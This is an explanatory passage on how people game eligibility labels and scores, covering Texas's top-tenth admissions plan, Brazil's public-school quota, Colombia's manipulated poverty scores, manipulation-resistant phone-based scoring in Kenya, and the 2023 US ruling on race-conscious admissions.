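The tags that are hardest to change also tend to be the ones people object to most. Standard tax theory would support taxing people by height or gender if these predicted earnings, but the US rejects such tags and accepts one for blindness. The economist Matthew Weinzierl argues that the theory omits part of what people mean by fairness. In his simulations, adding the principle that taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone led to accepting the blindness tag and rejecting those for gender, race and height.

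### Texas: ranking pupils within their own school

In 1996 a federal appeals court barred the University of Texas law school from considering race in admissions, and from 1997 a ban covered every public university in the state. Between 1995 and 1997, the share of black, Hispanic and Native American students fell from 20% to 16% at the University of Texas at Austin and from 20% to 13% at Texas A&M, the state's two most selective public universities. The legislature responded with a percent plan that, starting in 1998, let any pupil in the top tenth of their high school class attend any public university in Texas.

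The plan doesn't mention race, but it helps pupils at schools with low results, who are more often poor or from minorities. It also gives a pupil who would rank just below the top tenth at a strong school a reason to choose a weaker one. In *Jockeying for Position*, Cullen, Long and Reback followed three year groups from before the plan and three from after it, each from eighth to tenth grade. They used eighth-grade test scores to estimate each pupil's chance of reaching the top tenth at every nearby high school. They held the schools' standards at their original level so that a general rise in scores wouldn't look like movement between schools.

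They counted a pupil as having an opportunity if some nearby school in the same district offered a chance at least 20 percentage points higher than another. About a third of the able pupils in districts with several high schools had such an opportunity. The plan changed the choice of 1.1% of these pupils, or more than 140 in each year group. The share was 5.2% among those also likely to apply to one of the two selective universities.

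The 5.2% is the closest thing in this literature to a measured value of s for a label that people can change only by changing how they live. These pupils chose schools where the score needed for the top tenth was 19 percentile points lower, often by staying at the neighbourhood school instead of going to a magnet school, which draws pupils from a wide area. Cullen and colleagues consider their estimates a lower bound, because they couldn't see families who moved before the eighth grade, and the incentive later grew. Automatic admissions filled more than 80% of the places at Austin until the legislature capped them at 75%.

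If pupils could change schools freely, the top tenth of every school would contain only pupils from the top tenth of the state, the same pupils a single statewide cutoff would select. High schools made late moves less useful by requiring transferred pupils to attend for some time before counting towards the top tenth.

### Brazil: three years in a public school

Brazil's 2012 law made the label hard to acquire, because it reserves half of federal university places for students who spent all three years of high school in the public system. Private schools have better results on average, so a family that moves its child to a public school gives up that advantage. Mello (2021), in *Affirmative Action and the Choice of Schools*, measured how many families made this move. Some universities already reserved half of their places before the law and others reserved none, so she could compare regions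 where the law changed a lot with regions where it changed little.

Before the law, 15.3% of ninth-grade pupils in private schools moved to a public high school. Where universities had to introduce the whole reserve, the share rose by 4.7 percentage points, or nearly a third. If every region in the study had responded this strongly, about 12,000 more pupils would have moved each year, compared with about a million who were already in public schools.

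| Private-school pupils | Rise in moves to public schools, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| White | 3.6 |
| Non-white, who can also use the racial reserves | 7.1 |
| At schools that often send pupils to federal universities | 1.8 |
| At schools that rarely do | 10.8 |

Pupils at the richest quarter of private schools hardly moved. Those who did move went to high schools with exam results about 0.8 standard deviations lower than at the schools they would otherwise have attended. The requirement therefore sorted people by itself, since families at the best private schools had the most to lose by leaving. A false declaration is as easy for a pupil at an elite school as for one at a struggling school, so a rule that relies on declarations doesn't sort people this way.

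Some pupils moved for reasons other than qualifying, since moves also rose by 1.4 points among tenth and eleventh graders, who were too late to benefit. Mello suggests that families had come to think better of public schools, perhaps because they expected stronger classmates there.

The law also changed people's behaviour in ways that didn't involve switching schools. *Shifting Pathways* (Mello, Melo and Santos, 2026) reports that pupils the law targeted became 2.7% more likely to finish high school and 5.1% more likely to take the national entrance exam. Among other pupils, enrolment in federal universities fell by 7.3% but enrolment in private universities rose by 5.8%, so about as many went to university as before.

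### When moving serves the rule's purpose

A Texan who stays at her neighbourhood school and a Brazilian who leaves a private one are both telling the truth about where they study. Whether their choices harm the rule depends on its purpose. If the legislature wants to spread able pupils more evenly among schools, or to give better-off families a stake in public ones, these choices are part of the benefit. If it wants to help children who never had a choice of school, students who choose their school this way take some of the places meant for those children.

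Under the Texas plan, the moves slightly reduced the sorting of pupils by ability, but about one in five of the white pupils who moved displaced a black or Hispanic pupil from the top tenth. Minority pupils moved at higher rates, yet on average they displaced no white pupils, because the schools they moved to had few white pupils near the top. As a result, the group admitted automatically became slightly whiter. Both effects were small because few pupils moved.

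A designer who wants to limit a group to long-term members can lengthen the qualifying period or count only residence before the rule was announced. The second option removes any gain from moving, but it also excludes people who arrive later for ordinary reasons, and it becomes less accurate every year.

### Colombia: a score that officials could change

Many governments use a score instead of one attribute, so that no single answer decides who gets help. In the 1990s Colombia gave households a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on their housing, utilities, education, income and family make-up. Urban families scoring 47 or less were eligible for subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff interviewed the families and entered their answers.

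*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines records for about 18 million people. The central government explained the formula to municipal officials in the second half of 1997. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew each year. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which a low score brought no benefit, show no such gap.

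Much of the cheating must have happened in offices and not in people's homes. In one municipality, staff logged interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The gap at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which fits the idea that politicians were buying votes with health insurance. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget.

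A family would have struggled to change enough answers to cross the threshold, because an interviewer could see its house, but an official who had the formula could do it at a desk. A designer therefore has to consider how easily anyone who handles a tag, including staff and politicians, can change it. An office with an income threshold can run Camacho and Conover's test on its own records by comparing the number of people just below the threshold with the number just above it.

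In 2003 Colombia introduced a new questionnaire, kept the formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. But Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating the new version too.

### Kenya: a score built to survive disclosure

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tried to design a score that would still work when everybody knew the formula. They start from how much effort it takes to change each thing the score measures. Suppose a behaviour has weight β in the score, and changing it by d costs a person αd²/2γ, where α is larger for behaviours that are hard to change and γ is larger for people who are good at gaming. A person who gains one unit for each point of score does best by choosing

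d = γβ/α,

which raises the score by γβ²/α.

If the formula puts a weight of 2 on sending text messages, which are easy to change (α = 1), someone with γ = 1 gains 4 points and someone with γ = 2.5 gains 10. With the same weight on incoming calls, which depend on other people (α = 8), the gains are 0.5 and 1.25. The damage comes from the difference between people, which is 6 points for texts and 0.75 for calls, because the designer could subtract a gain that was the same for everyone. Björkegren and colleagues choose the weights that will fit best after people have responded to the formula, whereas ordinary methods choose those that best fit behaviour before people know it. This moves weight towards behaviours that are hard to change.

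They tested the method on 1,557 people in and around Nairobi, using an app that recorded how they used their phones:

1. In some weeks, the app only observed, which showed people's normal behaviour.
2. In others, it paid people to change one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. This measured how hard each behaviour was to change.
3. Finally, it offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use made them look like, for example, a high earner. Some saw more of the formula than others.

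Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing communication was easier to change than incoming. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found such changes 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th. Disclosing the formula made standard scores about 23% less accurate and the new scores about 8% less accurate.

This is good evidence that a designer can publish a formula without ruining it, at least over a few weeks and for small sums. But the scores were very poor measures of some traits to begin with. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so even a score that kept all its accuracy would be almost useless for finding poor people.

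Kenya now has a much larger scheme that depends on predicted income. Its Social Health Authority asks people dozens of questions about how they live and what they own, uses machine learning to estimate their income, and charges them a percentage of the estimate for health cover. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026), this moved costs onto the poorest. A family whose income the model overestimates would be charged too much even if the model were hard to game.

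### Using no label at all

A group-blind rule removes the reason to switch. With a single cutoff of 87.5, applicants to the admissions office gain nothing by reporting A or B, but no one from group B gets in. A reserve with freely chosen labels also admits no one from group B once a quarter of the people who would gain by switching do so, but below that share it still admits some. In this example, even a badly abused reserve never leaves group B worse off than no reserve.

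The case for dropping the label has to rest on its other drawbacks. When a tenth of the people who would gain by switching groups do so, a liar from group A with a score of 77 gets in while an honest member of A with 89 doesn't. Checks cost money and wrongly reject some people. Some critics also object to any rule that treats people differently by race, however well it works.

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court sided with such critics and held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. One analysis presented at the Harvard trial was close to the audit for switching. Peter Arcidiacono, an economist testifying for the plaintiffs, estimated that an Asian American applicant with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if white, 77% if Hispanic and 95% if black. Harvard disputed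 his analysis, partly because he left out applicants such as athletes and the children of alumni. Its expert, David Card, found no significant penalty against Asian Americans in the personal ratings.

Universities can no longer give an applicant an advantage for belonging to a racial group. They may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, as long as they credit the person's own qualities and do not use essays to rebuild the old system. The decision did not cover military academies. It also left universities free to favour applicants who have low incomes or come from particular schools, although opponents argue that doing so for its racial effect is also unlawful. Applicants therefore no longer gain an advantage by ticking a box for their race, but a persuasive essay about it might still help them, and admissions staff can seldom check whether it is true.

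Harvard had told the courts that it had studied more than a dozen race-neutral alternatives and that none would achieve its diversity aims while keeping its academic standards. In the first classes admitted after the ruling, which entered in 2024, black students made up about 5% at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, down from about 13% in previous years. Their share fell from 18% to 14% at Harvard and stayed at 14% at Yale. These figures don't settle whether Harvard was right. They also can't show which substitutes work, because universities differ in their applicants and in what they did to replace racial preferences.

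They may also be less reliable than earlier figures, because the share of Harvard's new students who didn't state their race rose from 4% to 8%. A university that takes race out of its decisions still needs data on race to measure gaps between groups. It can collect that data after making its offers, when the answers can't affect who gets a place.
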